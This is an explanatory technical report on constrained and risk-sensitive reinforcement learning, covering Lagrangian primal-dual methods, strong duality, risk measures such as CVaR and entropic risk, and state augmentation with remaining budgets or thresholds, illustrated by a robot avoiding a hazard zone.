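# Risk-sensitive and constrained reinforcement learning through state augmentation

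## Constrained decision problems and the usual way of solving them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a program, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Many tasks also limit something the reward does not measure, such as energy use, wear or time spent near people. Constrained reinforcement learning treats that limit as a separate requirement, and risk-sensitive reinforcement learning accounts for bad outcomes as well as the average one. State augmentation is used for both. It adds a running quantity, such as the remaining energy budget, to what the agent observes, so that ordinary reward-maximising algorithms can keep within the limit.

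*Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) describes a small navigation problem that contains most of the difficulties of constrained decision problems. A robot must reach a goal with a circular hazard zone in its way. It may enter the zone, where it incurs a cost for every unit of time, but it must not stay there long.

### The robot with and without a budget

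At each step the robot is in a state $s$ (its position and speed), takes an action $a$ (a motor command), collects a reward $r(s,a)$ and moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$. Those probabilities depend on the present state and action and on nothing earlier, which is the Markov property. States, actions, transition probabilities and reward, together with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, make up a Markov decision process (MDP). A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, for what the agent currently observes. The return of a run is its total reward, with the reward at step $t$ shrunk by $\gamma^t$, and the value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the average return of runs that start in $s$ and follow $\pi$. The best achievable value satisfies the Bellman equation:

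$$V^*(s)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^*(s')\Big].$$

In words, the best value from $s$ is the reward of the best action plus the discounted best value from wherever that action leads. The right-hand side does not depend on how the robot arrived in $s$. An optimal policy can therefore ignore the past and need not randomise, and the same policy is best from every starting state.

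A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost $c(s,a)$, here 1 inside the hazard zone and 0 outside it, and a cost budget $d$. Write $J_R(\pi)$ for the average return and $J_C(\pi)$ for the average total cost over runs from a fixed distribution of starting states. The task is then to

$$\text{maximise } J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d.$$

*Constrained discounted stochastic games* (2021) traces the theory back to Derman and Klein, and Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* is the standard reference. The constraint limits the average cost across runs, so a policy under which half the runs cost nothing and half cost 50 satisfies a budget of 25. Someone concerned about the runs that cost 50 needs a constraint on a risk measure or on every run instead.

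With a constraint, an engineer can set a limit in advance, such as a budget of 25 units of hazard time. The alternative is to drop the constraint and subtract a hand-picked multiple of the cost from the reward. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) argue in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that no simple relation links the chosen weight to the cost of the resulting policy, so tuning the weight can be as hard as the learning problem itself.

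### Putting a price on the cost

The usual method keeps the weight but adjusts it automatically. It rests on the Lagrangian,

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big),\qquad \lambda\ge 0,$$

where the multiplier $\lambda$ is a price per unit of cost. For a fixed price the term $\lambda d$ is a constant, and maximising $L$ is an ordinary MDP with the combined reward $r(s,a)-\lambda c(s,a)$. Any standard algorithm can train on it. Afterwards one measures the average cost of the trained policy and moves the price:

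$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(J_C(\pi)-d)\big),$$

with a small step size $\eta$. If the robot overspends, hazard time becomes dearer. If it underspends, the price falls, though never below zero. Then training resumes at the new price. Algorithms that alternate in this way between policy and multiplier are primal-dual methods.

Suppose the robot faces a single fork. The short way, through the zone, earns a reward of 10 at a cost of 50, the detour earns 4 at no cost, and the budget is 25. With multiplier $\lambda$, the short way scores $10-50\lambda$ and the detour scores 4, so the two tie at $\lambda=0.12$. The multiplier starts at zero, with step size $\eta=0.001$. The robot takes the short way and exceeds the budget by 25, so the multiplier rises by 0.025 each round until it reaches 0.125. The detour then scores higher, and its cost is 25 under budget, so the multiplier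 falls to 0.1 and the robot returns to the short way. From then on the multiplier alternates between 0.1 and 0.125. The average cost over each pair of rounds is 25, but neither round's policy solves the constrained problem. Finding the right multiplier is therefore not enough to find the right policy, which will matter later in this report.

Real training runs show similar swings. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that the standard rule is what control engineers call integral control, which reacts late because it responds to the accumulated excess. They add one term for the present excess and another for how fast the cost is changing. The problem has not gone away, since *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes another controller to damp the oscillation.

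The relative update speeds of the policy and the Lagrange multiplier also matter. Usually the policy is updated quickly and the multiplier slowly. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post on the theory, simulates a problem with one state and two actions and finds that only the slowly updated variable settles. With the usual speeds, the multiplier settles while the policy keeps swinging between its extremes.

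*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the multiplier at the optimum as a shadow price, the rate at which the best result improves as the constraint loosens. At the fork, one more unit of budget lets the robot take the short way 2 per cent more often, which is worth 0.12.

How much return is lost by meeting a cost limit depends heavily on the task and on the limit. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) trained policies at 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10 on eight simulated tasks and plotted return against cost. They then ran the automatic multiplier updates at several cost limits, with ten random seeds each. On a task in which a point robot must reach goals among hazards, the plain update earned a return of about 22.8 at a limit of 25 and only 6.6 at a limit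 of 10. On another, in which the robot moves in a circle, the same tightening caused no measurable loss of return (41.8 against 42.4).

The controller with the extra terms did not always help either. On the goal task with a limit of 10, it ended at an average cost of 27.5, while the plain update ended at 9.1. Spoor and colleagues found no update rule that was best in every case. The tasks were simulated and used only one setting of the controller's gains, so the result is a stronger reason to distrust benchmarks with a single cost limit than to reject any one rule.

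A limit of 25 is nevertheless fairly common in the field. The code example in SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods*, a documentation page for a library of such algorithms, also uses it. That example divides the combined training signal by $1+\lambda$ so that the signal does not grow with $\lambda$.

### Why a correct price exists

For any $\lambda\ge0$, the maximum of the Lagrangian over all policies is an upper bound on the best constrained return. This is because $J_C(\pi)-d$ is zero or negative for a policy within budget, so $L(\pi,\lambda)$ is at least $J_R(\pi)$. The dual problem is to find the $\lambda$ that makes this bound as low as possible. It is easy in one respect, because $L$ is a straight line in $\lambda$ for each policy, and the maximum of straight lines is a convex function. Strong duality holds when the lowest bound equals the best constrained return. It holds at the fork, where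 the bound at $\lambda=0.12$ is $4+0.12\times25=7$, and a robot that tosses a fair coin between the two ways earns 7 at an average cost of 25.

It is not obvious that this should hold in general, because $J_R$ and $J_C$ are not well-behaved functions of the policy. A change of action in one state alters which states the robot visits later, and the probabilities multiply along the run. The difficulty disappears with a change of variable. The occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted share of time that it spends on each pair of state and action:

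$$\rho^\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\Pr(s_t=s,\ a_t=a).$$

The shares add up to 1. Average return is the sum over all pairs of the reward there times the time spent there, and average cost has the same form:

$$J_R(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\rho^\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a),\qquad J_C(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\rho^\pi(s,a)\,c(s,a).$$

Both are linear in $\rho$. With $\gamma=0.99$, the weights of all time steps sum to 100, so a budget of 25 on discounted hazard time means the robot may spend at most a quarter of its discounted time in the zone.

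The possible occupancy measures also form a simple set. If $\mu$ is the distribution of starting states, a non-negative $\rho$ belongs to some policy exactly when, for every state $s$,

$$\sum_a\rho(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,\mu(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}\rho(s',a')\,P(s\mid s',a').$$

The time spent in a state must equal what starts there plus what flows in through transitions. These equations are linear, so a weighted average of two occupancy measures also satisfies them and is the occupancy measure of some policy. That policy generally isn't the one that averages the two policies' action probabilities in each state. When there are finitely many states and actions and the transition probabilities are known, the CMDP becomes a linear program, and a solver can find the optimum without multiplier updates.

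Paternain and colleagues use the same convexity for continuous states and actions. Let $R^*(d)$ be the best return at budget $d$. Suppose we mix the occupancy measures of the best policies for budgets $d_1$ and $d_2$, with weights $w$ and $1-w$. Return and cost are linear in the occupancy measure, so the policy with the mixed measure has cost at most $w d_1+(1-w)d_2$ and return $wR^*(d_1)+(1-w)R^*(d_2)$. The best policy at the mixed budget has at least this return, so $R^*$ is concave, which means that each further unit of budget adds no more return than the unit before it. At any interior budget $d$, there is therefore a straight line that touches the graph of $R^*$ and is never below it. The slope of that line is the correct Lagrange multiplier.

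The proof needs bounded rewards and the Slater condition, which requires that some policy satisfy every constraint with room to spare. The condition keeps $d$ away from the edge of what is feasible, where the touching line could be vertical and the price infinite. It also says how large the price can get. If a policy $\bar\pi$ stays under the budget by a margin $\xi$, strong duality gives

$$R^*(d)\ \ge\ L(\bar\pi,\lambda^*)\ \ge\ J_R(\bar\pi)+\lambda^*\xi,$$

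and hence $\lambda^*\le\big(R^*(d)-J_R(\bar\pi)\big)/\xi$. At the fork the detour has a margin of 25 and the bound is $(7-4)/25$, which is the price itself. For runs of $H$ steps with rewards between 0 and 1 the bound becomes $H/\xi$, the form in which *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (2026) uses it. A thin margin thus permits a very high price, and learning algorithms have to search a wide range.

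Neural networks cannot represent every possible policy, so the exact result weakens when they are used. Paternain and colleagues show that if the network can match any policy's action probabilities in every state to within a total error $\epsilon$, the loss in the dual value is at most proportional to $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. This bound grows as the agent looks further ahead. They acknowledge that the usual networks, which output a mean and sometimes a variance, are not universal approximators of this kind. Their convergence result also assumes that the reinforcement learning step comes within a fixed distance of the best policy for every value of the Lagrange multipliers.

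In their test, a simulated agent had to cross a river by a safe bridge or by a shorter unsafe one, which it had to avoid with 99 per cent probability. When a shortest-path algorithm solved the inner problem exactly, the gap between the two values almost vanished. When a single policy-gradient step replaced that algorithm, the gap closed more slowly and only approximately. The mathematics therefore supports the method when the inner problem is solved exactly, and how close a deep learning system comes to that has to be tested.

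Some neighbouring problems lack the guarantee or need a separate proof. When the objective is the undiscounted long-run average per step, Altman's linear-programming argument covers models in which every policy eventually settles into one recurring group of states. Yu, Baek and Lee (2026), in *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs*, extend strong duality to models in which some policy can reach any state from any other, apart from states that every policy eventually leaves for good. In these models, the occupancy measures of memoryless policies may form a non-convex set, but the set lacks only boundary points and the optimal value does not change. Their theorem requires only feasibility, and they use the Slater condition only to bound the Lagrange multiplier. Whether strong duality holds in more general models is an open question.

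Uncertainty about the transition probabilities can break strong duality. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which a policy must do well under the worst model in a range. The duality gap is positive in this example, but it is zero when the range contains only one model.

### When a memoryless policy is enough

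Occupancy measures also settle how much a policy must remember. Take any policy at all, including one that consults the entire past, and compute its occupancy measure $\rho$. Then define a memoryless policy by

$$\pi'(a\mid s)=\frac{\rho(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\rho(s,a')}.$$

In each state, $\pi'$ picks actions in the same proportions as the original policy did there on average. Substituting $\pi'$ into the flow equations shows that it has the same occupancy measure, and therefore the same average return and cost. Memoryless policies therefore suffice for limits on expected cost, which is the classical result in Altman's book.

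Memoryless policies may have to randomise, however. At the fork, the only deterministic policy within budget is the detour, which earns 4, while the coin toss earns 7. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that with $M$ constraints some optimal memoryless policy uses at most $M$ more actions than a deterministic one, so a robot with one budget needs to randomise in at most one state, between two actions. Sometimes it doesn't need to randomise at all. Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2025), in *On the Feinberg-Piunovskiy Theorem and its extension to chattering policies*, show that for runs that end after a finite expected time, deterministic memoryless policies suffice if no single state has positive probability at the start or after any transition. Continuous noise in the robot's position then replaces the coin toss.

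Requiring a deterministic policy also makes a finite model harder to solve. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* proves that even checking whether any deterministic policy satisfies the constraints is NP-hard, by a reduction from the problem of finding a route that visits every point of a network exactly once. People may still want a deterministic policy, according to the post, because a system that chooses actions at random is hard to hold accountable.

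The result has conditions:

- The limit applies to an expected sum of costs.
- The distribution of starting states is fixed. The budget is a common pot for all the runs, so a policy that is optimal for one mix of starts may overspend or underspend for another, and no single policy need be best from everywhere.
- Reward and cost share one discount factor.
- The simple proof assumes finitely many states and actions, although *Denumerable Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Finite Approximations* extends the result to countably many and *The expected total cost criterion for Markov decision processes under constraints* to undiscounted totals, the natural measure for a run that ends at a goal.

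In a run with a fixed number of steps the time left counts as part of the state.

For expected costs, the classical theorem shows that the current state is enough to act on when the reward and the cost share a discount factor. With two factors there are two occupancy measures, one that weights the reward and one that weights the cost, and a single memoryless policy need not match both. *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards* proves that there is then an optimal policy that is memoryless and deterministic from some step onward, but may randomise and depend on the time before that step. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, define the CMDP with separate factors and remark that it is unclear whether the current state is enough to act on, a doubt that is justified in this more general setting.

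### Two paths that cross

Now suppose the budget of 25 applies to each run separately. Two paths to the goal cross at one point, which a robot reaches having used 20 units on the first path or 5 on the second. From there, a short route to the goal uses 10 more units and a detour uses none. The short route would bring the first robot's total to 30, so it must take the detour, while the second robot would reach only 15 and should take the short route. Both robots have the same position and speed at the crossing, so a policy based only on these must choose between the routes with the same probabilities for both. If it always chooses the short route, the first robot exceeds the budget. If it always chooses the detour, the second robot loses reward unnecessarily. If it chooses at random, the first robot still exceeds the budget some of the time.

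The difficulty disappears when the limit applies to the average cost. If half the runs arrive by each path and all of them take the short way, the average cost is 22.5, which is within the budget. If the budget were tighter, only the number of runs that take the short way would matter, since each one adds 10 units of cost and the same reward whichever path it arrived by.

Sootla and colleagues, whose drawing of crossing paths this example follows, claim that a record of past cost is often crucial for average limits as well. Under the conditions of the classical theorem, the record cannot improve the best achievable return, because a memoryless policy already attains it. The record can still be crucial for learning, since the theorem does not guarantee that a deep learning algorithm will find that policy. Their experiments suggest that the extra input stabilises training and improves results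 with average limits.

State augmentation solves the problem at the crossing by giving the policy the missing information. It replaces the state $s$ with a pair $(s,z)$, where $z$ summarises the relevant part of the past and a fixed rule updates $z from the latest state, action and cost. The pair is itself the state of a Markov process, and a policy that depends only on the current pair can do what no policy on $s$ alone can. Three choices of $z$ recur in the literature. A threshold variable starts at a chosen cost level and tracks how far the run is from exceeding it, which suits limits on the worst outcomes. A remaining budget starts at $d$ and falls as costs arise, so at the crossing it is 5 for the first robot and 20 for the second. A multiplier is the current penalty weight on breaking a constraint, and it keeps changing while the trained policy runs. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement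 Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) adds this multiplier to the state.

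## Choosing which feature of the cost to limit

A budget of 25 can apply to the average over runs, to each run separately (as at the crossing), or to something in between. The choice determines which policies are acceptable and what information about the past they need. Let $C$ be the total cost of one run. Since $C$ varies from run to run, we limit it by reducing its distribution to a single number and comparing that number with the budget $d$.

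Suppose a trained robot spends no time in the hazard zone in 90 per cent of its runs, 20 units of time in 8 per cent and 100 units in 2 per cent. Whether it keeps to a budget of 25 units depends on which feature of the cost the budget limits.

### Five limits on the same robot

An expected-cost limit requires $\mathbb E[C]\le d$. The robot's mean cost is $0.08\times20+0.02\times100=3.6$, so it passes easily.

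A chance constraint limits how often runs go over budget:

$$\Pr(C>d)\le\alpha.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the tolerated fraction of runs; many papers quote the confidence level $1-\alpha$ instead. The value at risk (VaR) expresses the same limit as a cost level:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(C)=\min\{x:\Pr(C\le x)\ge1-\alpha\}.$$

The VaR is at most $d$ exactly when the chance constraint holds. At $\alpha=0.05$, the robot's VaR (the 95 per cent VaR) is 20, since 98 per cent of its runs cost 20 or less, and the robot meets the constraint. At $\alpha=0.01$, its VaR is 100 and it violates the constraint.

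*Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) recommends VaR for tasks with a well-defined failure, such as a collision. When failures differ in size, VaR does not reflect the difference. A robot that has used 26 units has broken the budget for that run, and a chance constraint gives it no reason to avoid using another 100. VaR can also be misleading when risks add up. Suppose a route has two stretches, each of which independently incurs a cost of 100 in 4 per cent of runs. At $\alpha=0.05$ each stretch has a VaR of 0, but 7.8 per cent of runs incur at least one of the costs, so the whole route has a VaR of 100.

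Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of runs. The robot's worst 5 per cent consists of the 2 per cent that cost 100 and another 3 per cent that cost 20, so its CVaR is $(0.02\times100+0.03\times20)/0.05=52$, and it fails. An equivalent formula avoids sorting the runs:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\min_\eta\Big\{\eta+\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb E\big[(C-\eta)_+\big]\Big\},$$

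where $(x)_+$ is $x$ if positive and 0 otherwise. For the robot, the expression in braces is 72 at $\eta=0$, 52 at $\eta=20$ and 100 at $\eta=100$. The minimum is at the VaR, which is true in general. CVaR is never below the VaR or the mean, so a policy that meets a CVaR limit also meets the other two limits at the same budget and $\alpha$.

CVaR depends heavily on rare extremes. If 1 per cent of the robot's runs changed from a cost of 0 to a cost of 10,000, its VaR would stay at 20 while its CVaR would rise from 52 to 2,048. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (Shapiro and Li, 2026) proves that an arbitrarily small share of extreme outcomes can move CVaR by any amount, and notes that some authors count this as an advantage. This sensitivity is useful for a safety limit if the recorded extremes are real, but false readings from a faulty sensor can also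 push a policy over the limit.

Entropic risk takes all runs into account but gives expensive ones exponentially more weight:

$$\mathrm{Ent}_\beta(C)=\frac1\beta\log\mathbb E\big[e^{\beta C}\big],\qquad\beta>0.$$

With $\beta=0.02$, a run with a cost of 100 has about 7 times the weight of a run with zero cost, and the robot's entropic risk is 7.7. With $\beta=0.05$, the run has 148 times the weight, and the risk is about 28. The robot meets the limit only when $\beta$ is below about 0.0465. Chow and colleagues remark that the coefficient is often hard to choose. It also depends on the unit of cost, so switching from seconds to minutes requires multiplying $\beta$ by 60 to keep the same limit.

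One way to choose it starts from how rare a large cost should be. Since $\mathbb E[e^{\beta C}]\ge e^{\beta x}\Pr(C\ge x)$, a policy with entropic risk at most $d$ satisfies

$$\Pr(C\ge x)\le e^{-\beta(x-d)}.$$

With a budget of 25, this guarantees that at most 2.4 per cent of runs cost 100 or more if $\beta=0.05$, and at most 22 per cent if $\beta=0.02$.

The almost-sure constraint, $\Pr(C\le d)=1$, is the strictest of the five. The robot fails it because some of its runs have a cost of 100. Sootla and colleagues give the example of landing an aircraft, where a probability of 0.99 may not be enough. No policy can satisfy the constraint if a gust can blow the robot into the zone and hold it there for more than 25 units, however rarely.

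CVaR and entropic risk each have a parameter that moves them between the mean cost and the maximum cost. CVaR equals the mean at $\alpha=1$ and approaches the maximum as $\alpha$ falls to 0. Entropic risk approaches the mean as $\beta$ falls to 0 and the maximum as $\beta$ grows.

Discounting changes the meaning of all these limits because it gives later costs less weight. Chow and colleagues discount the cost in their CVaR limit, with finance and marketing in mind. They leave it undiscounted in their chance constraint because a future threat to safety often matters as much as a present one.

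### One formula for a family of risk measures

CVaR and entropic risk both belong to the optimized certainty equivalents (OCEs). For costs, Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, write measures of this form as

$$\mathrm{OCE}_g(C)=\min_\eta\big\{\eta+\mathbb E[g(C-\eta)]\big\}.$$

The function $g$ is convex and never decreases, with $g(0)=0$ and slope 1 at zero. If it has a kink there, 1 must lie between the slopes on either side. One can think of $\eta$ as money set aside in advance for an uncertain bill, where $g$ charges extra for a shortfall and gives back less than full value for a surplus.

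Choosing $g(t)=(t)_+/\alpha$ gives the CVaR formula directly. For entropic risk, take $g(t)=(e^{\beta t}-1)/\beta$. The quantity to minimise becomes

$$\eta+\frac1\beta\Big(e^{-\beta\eta}\,\mathbb E\big[e^{\beta C}\big]-1\Big).$$

Its derivative in $\eta$ is $1-e^{-\beta\eta}\,\mathbb E[e^{\beta C}]$, which is zero when $\eta=\frac1\beta\log\mathbb E[e^{\beta C}]$. At that point the bracket is zero, so the minimum equals $\eta$, which is the entropic risk.

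The mean corresponds to $g(t)=t$. *A Reductions Approach to Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, by Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), also lists the mean combined with the variance, and a weighted average of the mean and CVaR. They suggest the weighted average may be more relevant in practice because it covers both ordinary and bad runs. With equal weights, the robot scores $(3.6+52)/2=27.8$ and narrowly fails.

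VaR is not an OCE. Every OCE is convex, so the risk of the average of two random costs cannot exceed the average of their risks. VaR violates this on the route with two stretches, where each stretch has a VaR of 0 but the average of their costs has a VaR of 50.

The formula is useful for learning because, once $\eta$ is fixed, it reduces to the average of a function of the total cost. An algorithm that handles averages can then work on it if the state records enough of the cost so far.

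### Whole runs and single steps

Limits can also apply to the cost of single steps. Lee and colleagues draw a step at random from the policy's occupancy measure and limit the CVaR of the cost at that step. This can give a very different answer from limiting the run's total cost.

Two policies can have the same step-level risk but very different total costs. For example, policy A might incur a cost of 10 at one randomly chosen step of every ten-step run, while policy B incurs a cost of 10 at all ten steps in a tenth of its runs and nothing in the others. Under either policy, a randomly drawn step costs 10 with probability one tenth, so A and B either both satisfy or both violate any limit on step-level risk. But every run of A costs 10 in total, while a tenth of B's runs cost 100. The average over the worst tenth of runs, which is the CVaR at $\alpha=0.1$, is therefore 10 for A and 100 for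 B. With a budget of 25, A satisfies even the almost-sure constraint, while B violates the CVaR limit although its mean total is also 10.

Step-level risk is easier to optimise. With $\eta$ fixed, it is linear in the occupancy measure, like an expected cost, so the learner only has to replace the cost of each step with $\eta+g(c(s,a)-\eta)$ and does not need an augmented state. Lee and colleagues show that strong duality holds for each fixed threshold at which the Slater condition holds. It is an open question whether strong duality holds without such conditions when the threshold is also chosen.

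The step-level distribution also keeps late costs at full size. A cost of 100 at step 500 adds only 0.66 to a total discounted by 0.99 per step. In the step-level distribution it still counts as 100, with a small probability, and a sufficiently small $\alpha$ will capture it. Step-level limits therefore suit quantities that are dangerous at the moment they occur, such as speed, but not harm that builds up over a run, such as wear or hazard time.

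### Measuring risk once or again at every step

Even a limit that takes the whole run into account can measure risk in two ways. Let $\varrho$ be a risk measure such as CVaR, and $c_t$ the cost at step $t$. Total risk applies it once, and nested risk applies it again at every step to the costs still to come:

$$\varrho(c_0+c_1+c_2+\dots)\qquad\text{and}\qquad c_0+\varrho\big(c_1+\varrho(c_2+\dots)\big).$$

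The two approaches give the same result for averages. They also agree for entropic risk without discounting, because each logarithm cancels the exponential around it. *Regret Bounds for Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Xu, Gao and He, 2023) uses this fact to compare the two approaches. For CVaR the results generally differ.

Suppose a corridor is crowded in a tenth of runs, and $\alpha=0.1$. An empty corridor costs nothing. In a crowded one, the robot can wait, which always costs 50, or push through, which costs 100 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. Before the run starts, planning to wait gives a total CVaR of 50, because the crowded runs are the worst tenth. Planning to push through gives a total CVaR of 10, because just 1 per cent of all runs cost 100. The robot therefore plans to push through. If it then meets a crowd and recomputes the CVaR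 of the costs to come, pushing through has a CVaR of 100, because the worst tenth of its outcomes all cost 100. Waiting still has a CVaR of 50, so it now looks better.

Iancu, Petrik and Subramanian (2011), in *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures*, describe the general problem, in which one option can look riskier than another in every later situation and still look less risky now. A time-consistent criterion rules out such reversals. For this reason, *Stochastic Optimal Control With Dynamic, Time-Consistent Risk Constraints* (2015) builds its limits from nested risk, and it cites a theorem that, under weak assumptions, every time-consistent measure has this nested form. In the robot example, nested CVaR is 100 for pushing through and 50 for waiting from the start, so the robot plans to wait and does.

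The reversal under total CVaR comes from recomputing the CVaR midway with the same $\alpha$. It does not occur if the policy keeps using the threshold chosen at the start. In this example the best threshold is $\eta=0$, so the robot compares average remaining costs, which are 10 for pushing through and 50 for waiting. Shapiro and Li make the related point that whether a policy is time-consistent depends on the risk measures used at the later stages. For any policy that no other policy uniformly beats, they construct risk measures that make it time-consistent.

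Nested risk also has a computational advantage. When it is the only objective, it obeys a Bellman equation with $\varrho$ in place of the average, and some optimal policy depends only on the current state. Xu and colleagues take this result from *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* (Bäuerle and Glauner, 2020).

However, nested values are hard to interpret. Du, Wang and Huang (2022), in *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, evaluate a two-stage treatment at $\alpha=0.05$, with death scored as 1 and a full cure as 0. Each stage goes badly with probability 0.05, and the patient dies only if both do, which happens to one patient in 400. Nested CVaR still gives the treatment a risk of 1, the same as certain death, because the worst 5 per cent of outcomes at each stage are all bad. The treatment's total CVaR is 0.43.

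For the second treatment, whose stages go badly with probability 0.01, Du and colleagues calculate a nested CVaR of 0.2 and a total CVaR of 0.501, and conclude that the two criteria lead to different choices of treatment. Their total CVaR is wrong because they assume that all of the worst 5 per cent of patients score at least 0.5, when only about 2 per cent of patients do. The correct value is 0.2, so the second treatment is preferable under both criteria. The corridor example shows that the criteria can lead to different choices in other cases.

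Nested CVaR is usually, but not always, more cautious than total CVaR. Suppose half of all runs reach a state that always costs 10, and the other half reach a state that costs 40 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise. At $\alpha=0.5$ the two states have CVaRs of 10 and 8, so the nested value is 10. The total CVaR is 13, because the worst half of all runs includes the ones that cost 40. Wang and colleagues warn that nested risk can be too lax in some problems and too strict in others.

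Du and colleagues recommend total CVaR when a bad outcome means a larger loss, as in finance, and nested CVaR when it is catastrophic, as in flying an unmanned helicopter near people. Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, likewise note that total risk can allow visits to dangerous states as long as the risk of the whole run stays under control. Total risk is the more natural choice for a budget on total hazard time because its value describes whole runs.

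### What each limit requires the policy to remember

By the classical theorem, a policy needs no memory when the limit is on expected cost. For most limits on a run's total cost, it must track the cost so far, for the same reason as at the crossing. For CVaR, *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* (2023) shows that the amount left from a starting threshold is all the policy needs to know about the past. A chance constraint requires no such record if a single failure, such as a collision, ends the run, because the probability of failure is then an expected cost, with a cost of 1 for the failure.

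The robot needs no record of past cost when entropic risk is the only objective and there is no discounting, because past cost then multiplies $\mathbb E[e^{\beta C}]$ by the same factor whatever the robot does next. When entropic risk is a limit alongside an average reward, that factor matters because it scales $\mathbb E[e^{\beta C}]$ but not the reward. At the crossing with $\beta=0.05$, the short route adds 2.1 times as much to $\mathbb E[e^{\beta C}]$ for a robot that has used 20 units as for one that has used 5. A record of past cost can help with a nested limit alongside a reward for a similar reason.

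The survey *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (2021) notes that algorithms with an augmented state typically need more computing resources than those that use only the original state. The table lists the extra information each limit requires beyond the current state.

| Limit | Meaning | Memory needed | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | The average run costs at most $d$ | None | Energy use and wear across many runs |
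| Chance constraint (VaR) | At most a fraction $\alpha$ of runs cost more than $d$ | Cost so far; none if one failure ends the run | Collisions and other clear failures |
| CVaR | The worst fraction $\alpha$ of runs costs at most $d$ on average | Cost so far relative to a threshold | Financial losses and other harms that vary in size |
| Entropic risk | An exponentially weighted average is at most $d$ | Cost so far; none if it is the only objective and undiscounted | Tasks where all costs count but large ones count more |
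| Almost-sure constraint | Every run costs at most $d$, with probability one | Remaining budget | Aircraft landing, lane keeping |
| Step-level CVaR | The worst fraction $\alpha$ of steps stays within a set average | None | Speed limits |
| Nested CVaR | Risk, measured again at every step, is at most $d$ | None if it is the only objective; past cost can help if it is a limit | Helicopter control, treatment planning |

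## Optimising the worst outcomes by adding a threshold to the state

Minimising the CVaR of a run's total cost, with no reward to weigh against it, is simpler than limiting that CVaR while pursuing reward, so it helps to start there. *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria* (Bäuerle and Ott, 2011) turns this simpler task into an ordinary decision problem with one extra number in the state.

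### From a risk measure to an ordinary problem

The construction starts from the formula for CVaR as a minimum over a threshold $\eta$. The search for the best policy is also a minimisation, so the two can change places:

$$\min_\pi \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\min_\eta\Big\{\eta+\frac1\alpha\,\min_\pi\mathbb E_\pi\big[(C-\eta)_+\big]\Big\}.$$

For a fixed $\eta$, the inner problem is to minimise the expected excess of the total cost over $\eta$. This excess is not a sum of separate charges for each step, because a cost of 10 may add 10 to it, or nothing, depending on the other costs in the run. Bäuerle and Ott therefore carry the threshold in the state. It starts at $z_0=\eta$, and each cost reduces it:

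$$z_{t+1}=z_t-c_t.$$

After $T$ steps $z_T=\eta-C$, so the excess equals $(-z_T)_+$ and depends only on the final augmented state. The result is an ordinary MDP on pairs $(s,z)$ in which every step is free and the only charge comes at the end. Let $W_t(s,z)$ be the lowest expected final excess from state $s$ at step $t$ with threshold $z$. Then

$$W_T(s,z)=(-z)_+,\qquad W_t(s,z)=\min_a\mathbb E\big[W_{t+1}(s',\,z-c)\big],$$

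and working backwards from the last step gives the best action for every pair. What remains is to find the starting threshold that minimises $\eta+W_0(s_0,\eta)/\alpha$. When the policy runs, it starts with this threshold and subtracts the costs it observes.

### A two-step example

Suppose the first step costs 0 or 10 with equal chance, whatever the agent does. The agent then chooses between a sure cost of 4 and a gamble that costs 10 with probability 0.3 and otherwise nothing. The aim is to minimise the average cost of the worst 60 per cent of runs, so $\alpha=0.6$.

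An agent that always plays safe has a total cost of 14 in half its runs and 4 in the other half, so its CVaR is $(0.5\times14+0.1\times4)/0.6=12.33$. An agent that always gambles has a total cost of 20 in 15 per cent of runs, 10 in 50 per cent and 0 in the rest, so its CVaR is $(0.15\times20+0.45\times10)/0.6=12.5$. The best policy plays safe after a first cost of 0 and gambles after a first cost of 10. Its total cost is 20 in 15 per cent of runs, 10 in 35 per cent and 4 in 50 per cent, so its CVaR is $(3+3.5+0.4)/0.6=11.5$.

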